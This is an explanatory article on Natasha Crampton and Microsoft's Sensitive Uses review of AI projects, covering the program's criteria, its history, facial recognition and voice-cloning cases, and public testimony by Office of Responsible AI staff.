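# Natasha Crampton and the leadership of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program

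## What is Sensitive Uses review, and how did Natasha Crampton come to lead it?

Sensitive Uses review is Microsoft's internal process for examining AI projects that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Employees report such projects before release, including both Microsoft's own products and systems it builds for a single customer. Reviewers then give the project team guidance, set conditions on the work or turn it down. The Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI policy, runs the process and had handled more than 1,900 submissions by June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Natasha Crampton, a lawyer from New Zealand, has led the office since Microsoft created it in 2019 and is the company's first Chief Responsible AI Officer.

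### Crampton's career

Crampton is from Auckland, according to *Calling home*, a feature from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ. A speaker biography from ChIPs Network, a professional network for women in technology, law and policy, lists a law degree and a commerce degree with a major in information systems, both from the University of Auckland. She then worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety for law firms in New Zealand and Australia. One of the firms was Simpson Grierson, and in 2011 she became in-house counsel for Microsoft in the two countries, according to LawFuel's *The Visionary New Zealand Lawyer Leading Microsoft’s Ethical AI Revolution*.

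She spent seven years in those subsidiaries, helping customers in heavily regulated fields move to cloud computing. She then moved to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond and became senior attorney for AI, research and human rights. She also served as lead counsel to the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. If the dates in the two biographies are right, she had worked with Aether for only about a year when she took charge of the new office.

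In May 2023 Crampton said that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, across research, engineering, sales and other departments. LawFuel describes her as the head of a team of 350, which is probably a misreading of that figure. Her own office is presumably much smaller. According to her UN Global Compact biography, by 2024 she was also a vice president and served, in a personal capacity, on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. She still held the post in July 2026, when Euronews interviewed her for *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026), and she signed the foreword to Microsoft's transparency report that September.

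### Origin in the Aether Committee

The Sensitive Uses review process is older than the office that runs it. The fullest account of its beginnings is *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of Microsoft research leader Eric Horvitz. Horvitz founded the committee in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president, and went on to chair it. Aether brought together specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy from across the company and divided much of its work among expert groups. In 2017 one of these, the Sensitive Uses working group, proposed criteria for deciding which AI applications needed special scrutiny before deployment. Aether then set up and ran a review process based on those criteria.

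In 2019 Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI, and Microsoft moved several of the committee's functions there, including the reviews. Aether went back to advising and has since concentrated on new technical problems. Its experts studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model months before their general release.

Microsoft's dates for these steps differ slightly. In her May 2023 post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, Crampton wrote that the company began this work "nearly seven years ago", which implies 2016, but also that it began in 2017. Horvitz's page similarly dates Aether to 2016 but gives 2017 as its first year. This discrepancy matters less than the starting date of the case count. In a January 2021 post, Crampton counted reviews from July 2019, yet she also credited the review process with a refusal of police facial recognition as early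 as 2018. The published totals therefore appear to begin with the new office and omit anything Aether reviewed before it.

### The three criteria

Microsoft treats a development or deployment of AI as a Sensitive Use if its foreseeable use or misuse meets at least one of three criteria. In the 2026 wording, with the example that Microsoft gives for each, they are:

- "a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities", as with a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare
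- "significant physical or psychological injury", as with a safety alert system in an industrial workplace
- the potential to "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine" a person's ability to realize their human rights, as with computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble

The longer text of the criteria on Horvitz's page shows more clearly what they cover. Legal status includes whether the law recognizes someone as a minor, parent, guardian or citizen. Life opportunities include credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare benefits, and the terms on which people get them, so a system that only helps set the interest rate on loans would qualify. The rights listed include privacy and freedom of movement, thought, expression and peaceful assembly.

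The definition's three subjects have stayed the same since 2017, and Horvitz's page describes the definition as "remarkably stable", but the threshold differs between published versions. On Horvitz's page, a use or misuse must have "a significant probability" of causing the harm. A Microsoft training page, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, has what is probably an older wording, in which the first criterion covers only uses that might directly result in the denial of services such as housing or insurance. The 2026 version requires only that the use or misuse be foreseeable, so a project team could no longer leave out a misuse it had thought of but considered unlikely, as it could under a test of probability.

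A worked example in the *Impact Assessment Guide*, which Microsoft (2022) wrote for its own development teams, shows how far this goes. It concerns an imaginary system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. The team lists five possible uses:

| Possible use | Relation to the design |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff allocate beds | Intended |
| Administrators schedule work shifts | Intended |
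| Insurers deny benefits for stays longer than predicted | Unsupported |
| Staff deny patients treatment because of a prediction | Unsupported |
| Staff hack the system to manipulate nurses' shifts | Misuse |

The team compares each use with the criteria, concludes that all five are Sensitive Uses, and submits the system for review. The designers' good intentions do not affect whether they must report.

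### Sensitive, Restricted and unsupported uses

A Restricted Use is one that Microsoft limits or bars in advance. The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and updates the list from time to time, so a team has to check it at every assessment and follow the rules for any entry that applies. Sensitive Uses have no preset rules; instead, the team reports the use and the office works out what that project needs.

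Microsoft calls a use "unsupported" if it can reasonably foresee the use but did not design or evaluate the system for it, or if it advises customers to avoid it. The guide gives the example of using handwriting-recognition software to check whether a signature is genuine. A use can be both unsupported and Sensitive, like the insurer's denial of benefits in the hospital example, so a team cannot avoid review of a Sensitive use by declaring it unsupported. Microsoft gives the same three definitions in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure on a reporting platform of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

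The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI systems, requires checks for these uses. Microsoft issued the first version to its staff in the fall of 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. According to Crampton's 2021 post, the pilot teams liked its examples but struggled with how open-ended it was, and asked for concrete requirements. The second version, which Microsoft (2022) released publicly in June of that year, includes such requirements and sets numbered goals under six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness.

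Goal A2 of that version covers Restricted and Sensitive Uses. Teams must check for both at the start and at least once a year after that, report any Sensitive Use to the Office of Responsible AI, and follow any requirements from the review. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text but lists it as Microsoft (2024), two years after its release. Microsoft rebuilt the Standard again in 2026.

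### How a case moves through review

A case starts when an employee notices that a project may meet one of the criteria. The employee might be an engineer filling in an impact assessment, which the second version of the Standard requires early in development, or a salesperson talking to a customer. The employee files a report through a central submission tool. According to the training page, the tool routes the report to a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague in the same part of the business who acts as a link to the central office.

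The next step is triage, in which the champion, the office and the project team gather the facts and follow a guided process to assess how the system could affect individuals and society. They also search for precedents in similar earlier cases and can apply any they find. If they find none, or if the case needs more expertise, it goes to a panel of experts. According to Horvitz's page, the panel closely studies the case and related decisions to develop guidance for the product team and the company as a whole. Each new decision can then become a precedent for later cases.

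Reviewers may then recommend that the project team make technical changes, train the system's operators, or narrow the scope. They may also split a request, as they did when a law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for use both in traffic stops and inside prisons, or advise the team not to proceed at all.

The Office of Responsible AI sometimes remains involved after approval. Under the second version of the Standard, some Sensitive Uses have quality requirements beyond the system's ordinary ones, and the team must evaluate the system separately for that use. If the system misses the release criteria, the office reviews the results and decides what happens. Teams must also consult the office if a system already in a Sensitive Use later falls below its targets. The Standard does not show how often the office has stopped a release at this stage.

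The panel's membership has changed over time. While Aether ran the program, the Sensitive Uses working group reviewed cases first and passed hard or novel ones to the main committee. Aether brought unresolved questions to Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. The training page still describes the Aether working group as deliberating, but Horvitz's page places the whole process under the Office of Responsible AI. The training page also describes the office as handling the early steps, so it may reflect a transitional period after 2019 in which Aether's experts continued to deliberate.

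Less is public about who sits on the panel today. Horvitz's page mentions a review committee with "expertise spanning multiple areas" but gives neither names nor numbers. In its 2026 report, Microsoft writes that the office works closely with product engineers and with the teams that build solutions for customers and partners. Their projects are the ones under review, and the report does not make clear whether any of them have a vote. Crampton's office manages the cases, but a companion training page from Microsoft names the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters.

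### The office's place in the company

Microsoft calls its arrangement a hub-and-spoke model, and Crampton has written that it copies the way the company already handled privacy, security and accessibility. In her 2021 post, she places three bodies in the hub: Aether for expertise, the Office of Responsible AI for policy and governance, and a group called Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering for tools. The office has four jobs: writing internal policy, helping teams and customers adopt it, reviewing Sensitive Uses, and helping to shape new laws and standards. The people who judge individual cases therefore work in the same office as those who write the company's rules and those who take its views to lawmakers.

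The champions are the best-known part of the spokes. Company leaders appoint them from engineering and sales teams, and the champions do this work on top of their full-time jobs. They raise awareness, advise their managers and escalate possible Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's training material describes their role as informing decision-makers "instead of policing". Projects reach the reviewers by this route only if a champion or another employee reports them.

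In the 2023 post, Crampton defended Microsoft's closure of a separate Ethics & Society team. The company had moved some of the team's members into product design and research teams before winding down the rest, which affected seven people. She argued that a single team responsible for ethical AI would not meet the company's objectives, and that specialists were more effective inside the product groups.

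The office sits below the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council meets quarterly and consists of corporate vice presidents from every area of the business, according to the 2026 report. Responsible AI leaders also brief the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors.

Crampton wrote in May 2023 that she reported to Smith, who had co-founded Aether and already chaired the council. This gave her office a short reporting line to the top of the company. Her statement is still the latest direct evidence of whom she reports to, so it is uncertain whether the arrangement continues. The 2026 report confirms her title and Smith's place on the council but does not state whom she reports to. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a section of the company's blog, listed a post by Jenny Lay-Flurrie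 and identified her as vice president of a "Trusted Technology Group", but did not indicate whether Crampton's office belongs to that group.

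## Why does Crampton rely on case-by-case review instead of fixed rules?

Crampton's main reason is that people use AI in too many different circumstances for Microsoft to write all the rules in advance. She wrote in Microsoft's January 2021 post on putting AI principles into practice that the field moves fast and depends on fine distinctions, so it is impossible to reduce every social and technical consideration to "an exhaustive set of pre-defined rules". Some projects will therefore fall into grey areas that someone has to think through. Reviewers deliberate only when no precedent fits, and some of their decisions lead to new "red lines", uses that Microsoft then refuses in general.

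Case-by-case review still leaves plenty of room for rules. Microsoft has its Restricted Uses, and each red line adds another rule. Crampton claims that the company could not have written them all before it saw the cases. Common-law courts build rules from individual judgments in much the same way, although they publish their judgments and Microsoft does not.

Her first premise is easy to accept, since reviews rose after March 2020 as teams and customers looked for ways to use AI against Covid-19, which nobody drafting a list in 2019 would have foreseen. But this does not mean a company has to wait for a case before making a rule. It could ban a broad class of uses first and make exceptions later, an option the post does not discuss. Microsoft did something close to this in 2020, when it stopped selling facial recognition to American police.

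Crampton had reasoned similarly at a forum in Brussels in early 2020. Information Age's *How does the Microsoft Office of Responsible AI ensure compliance?* gives only the speaker's surname and her position as head of the office, but McQuire's *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum* names Natasha Crampton among the speakers at a Microsoft event in Brussels at about that time, so the speaker is almost certainly her. She welcomed the European Commission's plans to regulate AI and favored an "incremental approach" that allowed for hard questions. Her examples of sensitive cases were a loan refused because software misidentified the applicant, and city-wide surveillance in a country with a weak human rights record.

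Crampton returned to the idea in *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, a Microsoft interview from the time of the company's first AI-powered Bing search. She said that in many areas her team knew the right questions but did not yet have the answers, and would "build up patterns and answers" over time.

### Three lessons from the early reviews

The 2021 post lists three things Microsoft learned from complex cases. The first is that risk depends on the use. Reviewers had to work out what would happen to people if a system failed or someone misused it, and whether the technology was ready for that job. The second is that systems need testing in real conditions as well as in the laboratory. The third is that customers need clear information to deploy a system responsibly.

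Microsoft's speech recognition shows why the second lesson matters. In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text products from five companies made far more mistakes with Black speakers. Microsoft's product did best but still got 27 percent of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 15 percent for white speakers, according to Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), a reprint of Kashmir Hill's report for The New York Times. In her June 2022 post for Microsoft, Crampton acknowledged that testing before release had not properly covered the diversity of people's speech. The company then hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied data. Microsoft's own checks had also missed this problem, which outside researchers exposed.

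The third lesson led to Transparency Notes, documents that describe what a system can and cannot do for customers who use it. Microsoft wrote the first one for its Face service. In Brussels, Crampton had also suggested building limits into the product, for example by preventing it from capturing an image in poor light. Microsoft later released a milder version, a tool that flags bad lighting, blur and awkward head angles. Sarah Bird announced the tool in Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022) and explained that poor images had caused some errors first attributed to unfairness.

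### The police and prison cases

Crampton gives one detailed example of a red line. A police department in California wanted to use real-time facial recognition on officers' body-worn cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. The reviewers judged this premature because they had technical doubts about recognizing faces in an uncontrolled setting and came to think that society needed to debate the technology and pass laws on it first. Microsoft turned down the deal. Crampton dates the red line to 2018, so her office inherited it from Aether.

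Brad Smith had made the refusal public at Stanford University in April 2019. According to Claims Journal (2019), he said that officers wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would wrongly hold women and members of minorities for questioning more often, because the training pictures showed mostly white men. In the same talk, Smith said Microsoft had also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free", because this would suppress freedom of assembly. But he said it had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, because it expected the environment to be limited and safety to improve.

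Microsoft's training page on Sensitive Uses describes a case that resembles both the refusal in California and the prison deal. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. Aether's working group decided on each use separately. It would not support the use at traffic stops, which it also called premature. It accepted the two prison uses as a proof of concept, on condition that humans kept control, the customer trained its staff, and the two sides exchanged feedback. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before going further.

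The accounts overlap, but they differ in several details:

| | Smith's account | Crampton's account | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | California law enforcement agency | Local California police department | Law enforcement agency, no location given |
| Patrol request | Face scans of anyone pulled over | Real-time recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras | Identity checks at traffic stops |
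| How it ended | Microsoft refused | Microsoft turned down the deal | Microsoft would not support it, and the customer dropped it |
| Prison use | Accepted for an unnamed prison | Not mentioned | Accepted for the same agency, as a trial |

The training example could be a fuller account of the California case that includes the prison Smith mentioned, since both accounts use the word "premature" and raise the risk of misidentifying women and minorities. The dates fit less well, because the example gives a role to the Office of Responsible AI, which did not exist in 2018. Microsoft may have updated the names of the bodies when it wrote the course, or it may have received two similar requests. No public source confirms that the customer was the same, so it is safer to treat the cases as separate.

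The training example is nevertheless the best public evidence for Crampton's first lesson. A flat ban on facial recognition for law enforcement would have blocked the prison trial, and a general permission would have allowed its use in traffic stops. Because the reviewers considered each use separately, they could give the same customer different answers about the same technology.

### From one refusal to a general ban

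Microsoft's 2018 red line was narrow. That December, the company promised to be open about the shortcomings of its facial recognition but did not rule out sales to police. It did not do that until June 2020, when Smith said Microsoft would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that IBM and Amazon had already acted, Amazon only a day earlier. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were also under way. The wider ban may have drawn on the earlier reviews, but competitors and public pressure are at least as likely an explanation.

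Both decisions are now written policy. Microsoft's Transparency Note for the Face service prohibits use of the service by or for state or local police in the United States. It also prohibits police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The note gives the example of a patrol officer using a camera to search a database of suspects or former inmates, which is very close to the California request. The narrower decision therefore became a worldwide rule, while the broader ban applies only in the United States and does not mention federal agencies.

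The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers extends the two bans to the company's AI services generally. Biometric Update reported a similar change to the terms for Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

Other police uses remain possible. The Face note approves identifying a suspect whom police have already caught, provided the suspect is an adult, a government authority has specifically authorized the identification, and the courts are fair and independent. Owen Larter of Microsoft also told Canadian parliamentarians, in a hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, that the company offers facial recognition for law enforcement and security, subject to Sensitive Uses review.

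### Custom Neural Voice and limits on facial recognition

Crampton's June 2022 post, published with the public release of the Responsible AI Standard, gives a second example of review turning into policy. The example concerns Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that creates a synthetic voice almost identical to a real person's. AT&T used it for a talking Bugs Bunny in a store, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone. McQuire, a technology analyst, predicted in 2020 that products like this would test Crampton's office. He pointed to a case, not involving Microsoft's technology, in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice and got an employee to wire them more than $240,000.

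According to Crampton's 2022 post, Microsoft's review of the service led the company to add three layers of control. It restricted which customers had access, defined acceptable uses in advance, and built in technical checks that the speaker was actively taking part. She credits the responsible AI program as a whole, "including the Sensitive Uses review process", so it is unclear which controls came from the Sensitive Uses reviewers.

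The technical checks have since become detailed rules for customers. Under the 2025 code of conduct, if a customer's product lets members of the public create a voice, each person may copy only their own voice. They must read a newly generated script aloud, since old recordings are not allowed, and record a statement of consent that Microsoft can compare with the other recordings. The code also forbids simulating a politician's voice, even if the politician agrees.

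Microsoft then applied the same pattern to facial recognition. From June 21, 2022, new customers had to apply for access and explain what they wanted it for, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to get approval. Microsoft limited the service to customers and partners it manages directly, and to a list of acceptable uses. Software that detects faces without identifying anyone stayed open to all.

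This example shows what Crampton means by learning from reviews better than the police case does. The controls began with one speech product and carried over to a different technology because both were useful tools that could do serious harm in the wrong hands.

### Why Microsoft withdrew emotion inference

In the same post, Crampton announced that Microsoft would retire features of its Face service that inferred people's emotions, gender, age and other attributes from their faces. Under the heading "fit for purpose", she presents this as part of bringing the service into line with the Standard, rather than as another result of Sensitive Uses review.

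Microsoft's 2022 Standard has separate goals for fitness for purpose and Sensitive Uses. The fitness goal requires every system to solve the problem it is meant to solve. Teams must document how well a model's output represents what it is meant to measure. If the evidence does not support a use, they must either stop promoting that use and warn customers, fix the shortfall, or discontinue the system.

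Emotion inference fails this test fairly clearly. Microsoft's *Impact Assessment Guide* uses it as an example, noting that emotion, unlike smiling, is an internal state. The retired tool sorted expressions into eight categories, such as anger, contempt and surprise. Crampton told The New York Times that expression varies greatly across cultures, regions and individuals, and that she doubted that a face reliably shows what someone feels.

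The withdrawal of the other attributes is harder to explain this way, since software can presumably tell whether someone has a beard. Bird's main reason was that customers could misuse them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Crampton added that the gender classifier recognized only two genders, which was "not consistent with our values". Microsoft kept the features for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind and low-vision people. Its decision therefore seems to have rested on both the features' validity and the danger of offering them to everyone.

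Sensitive Uses review had a smaller part here. Crampton wrote that Microsoft would carefully examine every system that claims to infer emotions, from faces or anything else. Microsoft would test each system's validity at the start under the fit-for-purpose rule, and Sensitive Uses review would provide "nuanced guidance" on those with a high impact. Microsoft has since become stricter with customers, and its 2025 code forbids them to infer emotional states from facial expressions, speech patterns or other physical and behavioral traits. The code does not treat age range, hair color or a smile as sensitive attributes, although Microsoft had withdrawn detection of all three in 2022.

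### Objections to relying on discretion

Reviewers who decide case by case could treat similar cases differently. NPR's Audie Cornish asked Smith where the line was, given that Microsoft had refused the police but supplied a prison. He said that a prison holds relatively few people, so the system could identify them correctly. He added that it would keep prisoners safe "by knowing who was where and at what time", according to the transcript in WKMS's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Discusses The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence*.

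That is a reasonable answer about accuracy, but it leaves out consent. In its Face note, Microsoft now advises customers to avoid places where people cannot opt out of enrollment, which would normally include prisons. The 2025 code goes further and bars real-time identification or persistent tracking without a person's valid consent. It is hard to see how the system Smith described would comply. Microsoft may have changed its position since 2019 or may make an exception for prisons.

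Microsoft generally responds to concerns about consistency by pointing to its use of precedents. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a "consistent risk management approach" and a new internal tool that collects the Standard's requirements in one place. The tool should help teams follow the same steps, but two panels could still weigh the same facts differently.

Outsiders cannot check this, because Microsoft does not publish its precedents. A spokesman declined to name the customers that Smith said the company had turned away, perhaps for good commercial reasons. But the training example shows that Microsoft can explain the facts, the split decision and the conditions without identifying anyone. It has rarely done so. Its May 2023 paper on AI governance used the California refusal again, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its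 biometric tech* reported. The closest Microsoft comes to answering this objection is publishing the resulting rules in Transparency Notes and codes of conduct. These list what customers may not do, but usually omit which case led to the rule and what arguments the reviewers rejected.

The reviewers also work for the company that wants to make the sale. McQuire, who mostly admired Microsoft's program, conceded that a cynic could see it as a way to bring business to Azure, the company's cloud service. When Microsoft withdrew emotion inference, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested that companies might be giving up face analysis because it disturbs people more viscerally than other dubious AI, and because some of it makes little money. He expected them to keep invasive products that earn a lot, such as targeted advertising. Narayanan was talking about companies' choice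 of products, not review panels, but his point suggests that a good test of a panel is whether it ever stops something lucrative. The public cases do not show whether Microsoft's reviewers have done so, because the company could not say how many people used the features it withdrew and has not disclosed what the California deal was worth.

Microsoft's leaders have partly conceded the point about independence. In January 2019 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that self-regulation was important but not sufficient, according to Biometric Update's *Responsible use of facial biometrics in focus at World Economic Forum* (2019). In a passage quoted by Packt, Smith argued that it made more sense for elected governments to regulate companies than the reverse. Crampton herself said in the interview about Bing that "it can't just be people at Microsoft making all the decisions". She proposed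 user research and continuing conversations with civil society groups, which would let outsiders influence the reviewers but not vote on their decisions.

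## What have other Office of Responsible AI leaders said about the program?

Crampton's colleagues have also described Sensitive Uses review in public, most fully on a Microsoft podcast and in Ottawa, where two of them spoke to Canadian parliamentarians. No testimony by Crampton herself is known. Microsoft has also sent witnesses to committees in London. Owen Larter gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for *Large language models* (2023), and Ginny Badanes, general manager of Microsoft's Tech for Society group, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

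### Owen Larter on facial recognition

Larter, then Microsoft's director of responsible AI public policy, appeared before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee in 2022. The committee was studying the use and impact of facial recognition, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. In his opening statement, as recorded by the House of Commons, Larter said that people were already using the technology and that it now needed regulation.

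Larter told the committee that Microsoft's responsible AI program had three parts: a company-wide governance team of researchers, engineers and legal and policy staff; the Responsible AI Standard; and Sensitive Uses review. When a project meets any of three triggers, which match Microsoft's three criteria, the governance team meets to "review whether we can move forward", according to openparliament.ca. He said this applied to all of Microsoft's systems, including facial recognition.

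Larter described the criteria more broadly than the written policy does. He counted any potential for harm, while the policy covers only "significant" injury and "consequential" effects on a person's life. He also gave the impression that the whole team meets over every such project, but reviewers can settle a case from precedent, according to Microsoft's training page. He was probably simplifying for a short spoken answer, since the written policy of that period has both limits.

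### Amanda Craig and Canada's AI bill

The second witness was Amanda Craig, senior director of public policy in the Office of Responsible AI. She testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on February 7, 2024 (*Evidence, Number 109*, 2024). The committee was examining Bill C-27, which never became law. The bill included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act with rules for "high-impact" systems.

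Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal member, asked how the law could separate high-impact from low-impact systems without wasting officials' time on the harmless ones. Craig called this "a really hard but important question" and said Microsoft had faced it too when setting up its own governance. She then described the three categories of Sensitive Use. For the second, which covers physical or psychological safety, she gave as examples safety-critical systems in infrastructure and systems that vulnerable people might use.

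Craig offered the criteria as a loose model and did not ask the committee to write Microsoft's three categories into the bill. She said it was useful to have a framework of "triggers for higher risk", to which legislators could add specific uses, such as education and employment, when they were ready. She said they would also need a controlled way to update the list. She formally asked the committee to define high-impact AI more narrowly, match the requirements to the level of risk, and rethink enforcement, including the criminal penalties. When Brad Vis, a Conservative member, later asked about those penalties, she said she knew of no other OECD country taking that approach.

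The criteria were also not very different from those the other companies' witnesses favored. Amazon's witness, Nicole Foster, had just proposed starting with decisions that affect a person's human rights or health and safety. Meta's and Google's witnesses preferred a threshold of "material harm".

Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked where disinformation and electoral interference would fit in a definition based on health, human rights and safety. Craig understood him to be asking about Sensitive Uses and replied that disinformation would "certainly fit", as potential psychological harm or an effect on human rights.

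That answer is hard to reconcile with her main complaint that the bill covered too much. She objected that it would impose the same rules on a system that approves mortgages and one that plans delivery routes. The Logic reported that all four companies opposed the bill's approach to risk. But Microsoft's own criteria count foreseeable misuse, so if a risk of disinformation is enough to qualify, almost any system that writes text could be a Sensitive Use. An employee who reports a project starts a discussion with reviewers, while the bill would have brought audits and possible criminal penalties. Broad criteria suit internal screening better than criminal law, which is a good reason to borrow Microsoft's method without copying the wording of its criteria.

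### How Daniel Kluttz's team works

In *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft Research podcast, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discussed what AI governance could learn from genome editing. Daniel Kluttz is a partner general manager in the Office of Responsible AI and leads its Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program. A sociologist and former lawyer, he came from Berkeley in 2019, when the office was starting to run the reviews, so he knows the cases more directly than either policy director.

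Kluttz told Kathleen Sullivan, the host, that the Sensitive Uses side of the program is Microsoft's "internal consulting and oversight function" for its higher-risk AI deployments. His multidisciplinary team works closely with a product team, then gives it "bespoke requirements" that apply Microsoft's general rules to that system's particular use. The Emerging Technologies side gives quick guidance on new capabilities before the company finishes writing formal policy.

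Sullivan then asked how Microsoft defines a Sensitive Use and what happens next. Kluttz repeated the three criteria and added that his office first decides whether a reported project falls within the program. The office starts consulting only if it does, so not every reported project gets a full review.

Kluttz said the reviewers may worry less about "a new spin on an old thing" than about a new technology or a new risk. This approach fits the use of precedents, but it relies on the reviewers to recognize when a familiar product has become dangerous in a new setting.

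He was less specific about actual cases. When asked for his most memorable one, he chose Bing Chat, the first big company-wide effort to deploy OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Microsoft's transcript. He praised the cooperation between his team, engineers and researchers but did not describe any conditions the reviewers set.

Kluttz also explained why evidence for such reviews is hard to get. "Trust in AI", for example, is too vague to measure directly, so researchers first have to identify observable signs of it. Microsoft wants to build such measures into a shared platform where product teams can run automated tests at scale, and then add more targeted testing by people.

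### Lessons from genome editing

The other guest on the podcast was Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She explained that American policymakers decided in the 1980s to regulate the uses of biotechnology through existing agencies instead of regulating the technology itself. The Food and Drug Administration handles gene therapies, for instance, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture oversee most releases into the environment.

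Charo also distinguished hazards from risks. An edit that changes the wrong gene is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely it is to hurt someone in a given application. A mistake that changes a person for life therefore needs more care than the same mistake in a laboratory.

Kluttz called her comments "music to my ears". He said general-purpose AI has so many uses that what matters is who will use it and in what field. Adapting her summary of biotechnology law, he said "we regulate the things that use AI" and that Microsoft thinks of its internal oversight the same way. This is close to Crampton's argument that risk depends on how AI is used. Kluttz admitted the comparison with biotechnology is inexact, because AI has separate layers: models, the platforms that offer them, and the applications built on top.

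Kluttz took a second lesson from Charo's point that regulators need to know who is using a tool and for what. Some of the higher-risk services on Microsoft's Azure cloud went through close individual review, then "graduated" into a standing program called Limited Access, much as Crampton described for Custom Neural Voice. He added that technical controls can also alert Microsoft to worrying uses after release.

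Charo also described two kinds of market control. New drugs need approval before sale, while most familiar foods don't, but the authorities withdraw them if a problem appears. When Sullivan asked how Microsoft learns from products already in use, Kluttz said it collects data and listens to customers, their end users, governments and civil society groups. Microsoft can then adjust a system if people are using it in ways the company did not foresee.

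Kluttz did not address a weakness in the analogy, which is that a drug company cannot approve its own drug, but Microsoft's reviewers work for the company whose products they assess. Their closest counterparts in Charo's account are university biosafety committees, which check certain genetic experiments for dangers the researchers missed. Even those committees exist because of government rules, and outside regulators also oversee products that leave the laboratory.

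Regulating by use can also leave gaps. Charo gave the example of a mosquito edited so it cannot transmit dengue fever. It was unclear whether the drug regulator or the agriculture department was responsible for it. Sensitive Uses review should have fewer such gaps because its three criteria apply in every industry.

### Mike Jackson and Steph Ballard

Mike Jackson is the office's head of AI governance, enablement and legal. In a 2026 Microsoft article on AI projects in the company's own IT department, he describes a "multi-year journey" that began with the need to support innovation in a way that builds trust. He says the program has grown "through a series of building blocks" but does not discuss Sensitive Uses.

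The rest of the article is more useful on how reviews work. An engineering team registers each new system in an internal tool, and the team's answers determine which reviews the system needs. Before release, the team documents the system's data, possible harms and safeguards. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other groups then examine any system that involves a sensitive use or generative AI. The IT department had more than 80 AI projects under way, which helps explain why it wanted a single standard process.

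Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, works mainly on the general rules. The University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) credits her with helping to build baseline security requirements for AI teams. She discusses "frontier risks", such as using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, and designing human values into systems from the start. In an earlier Microsoft feature, she compared the Responsible AI Standard to a map that guides teams past potential harms. These comments include little about how reviewers decide a case.

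### Is review advice or a gate?

The program is both a gate and a consulting service, though the speakers stress different sides. Larter described a gate when speaking of "whether we can move forward", and so did Crampton when recounting the police contract that Microsoft refused. Kluttz mostly described a consulting service and did not mention refusal as an outcome. But his team issues requirements, and he also spoke of deciding how closely to "gate" a use of the technology.

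Their audiences may partly explain the difference. Larter was reassuring legislators worried about facial recognition, while Kluttz was speaking on a company podcast and had good reason to make his team sound helpful to engineers. The article on Microsoft's IT department has the same tension. It denies that the stages are "a set of hurdles", but says a project can go live only if it "clears all the requirements and reviews".

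Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard supports the stricter reading, since it makes both reporting and compliance mandatory. Microsoft also counts these reviews among its "pre-release reviews" in its 2026 transparency report. A team therefore cannot treat the process as optional, even if most of its contact with the reviewers feels like advice.

### Who makes the final decision?

None of the colleagues answered this clearly. Larter came closest, saying that the governance team reviews whether a project can proceed, but he did not explain what happens if its members disagree or a product leader objects. Kluttz said his team decides whether a case is in scope and writes the requirements, but he did not mention appeals. Craig, Jackson and Ballard did not address the question in these statements.

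Crampton's published account of the California case is no more specific, since she attributes the refusal to Microsoft as a whole. The best evidence is still the training page that lists the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive matters.

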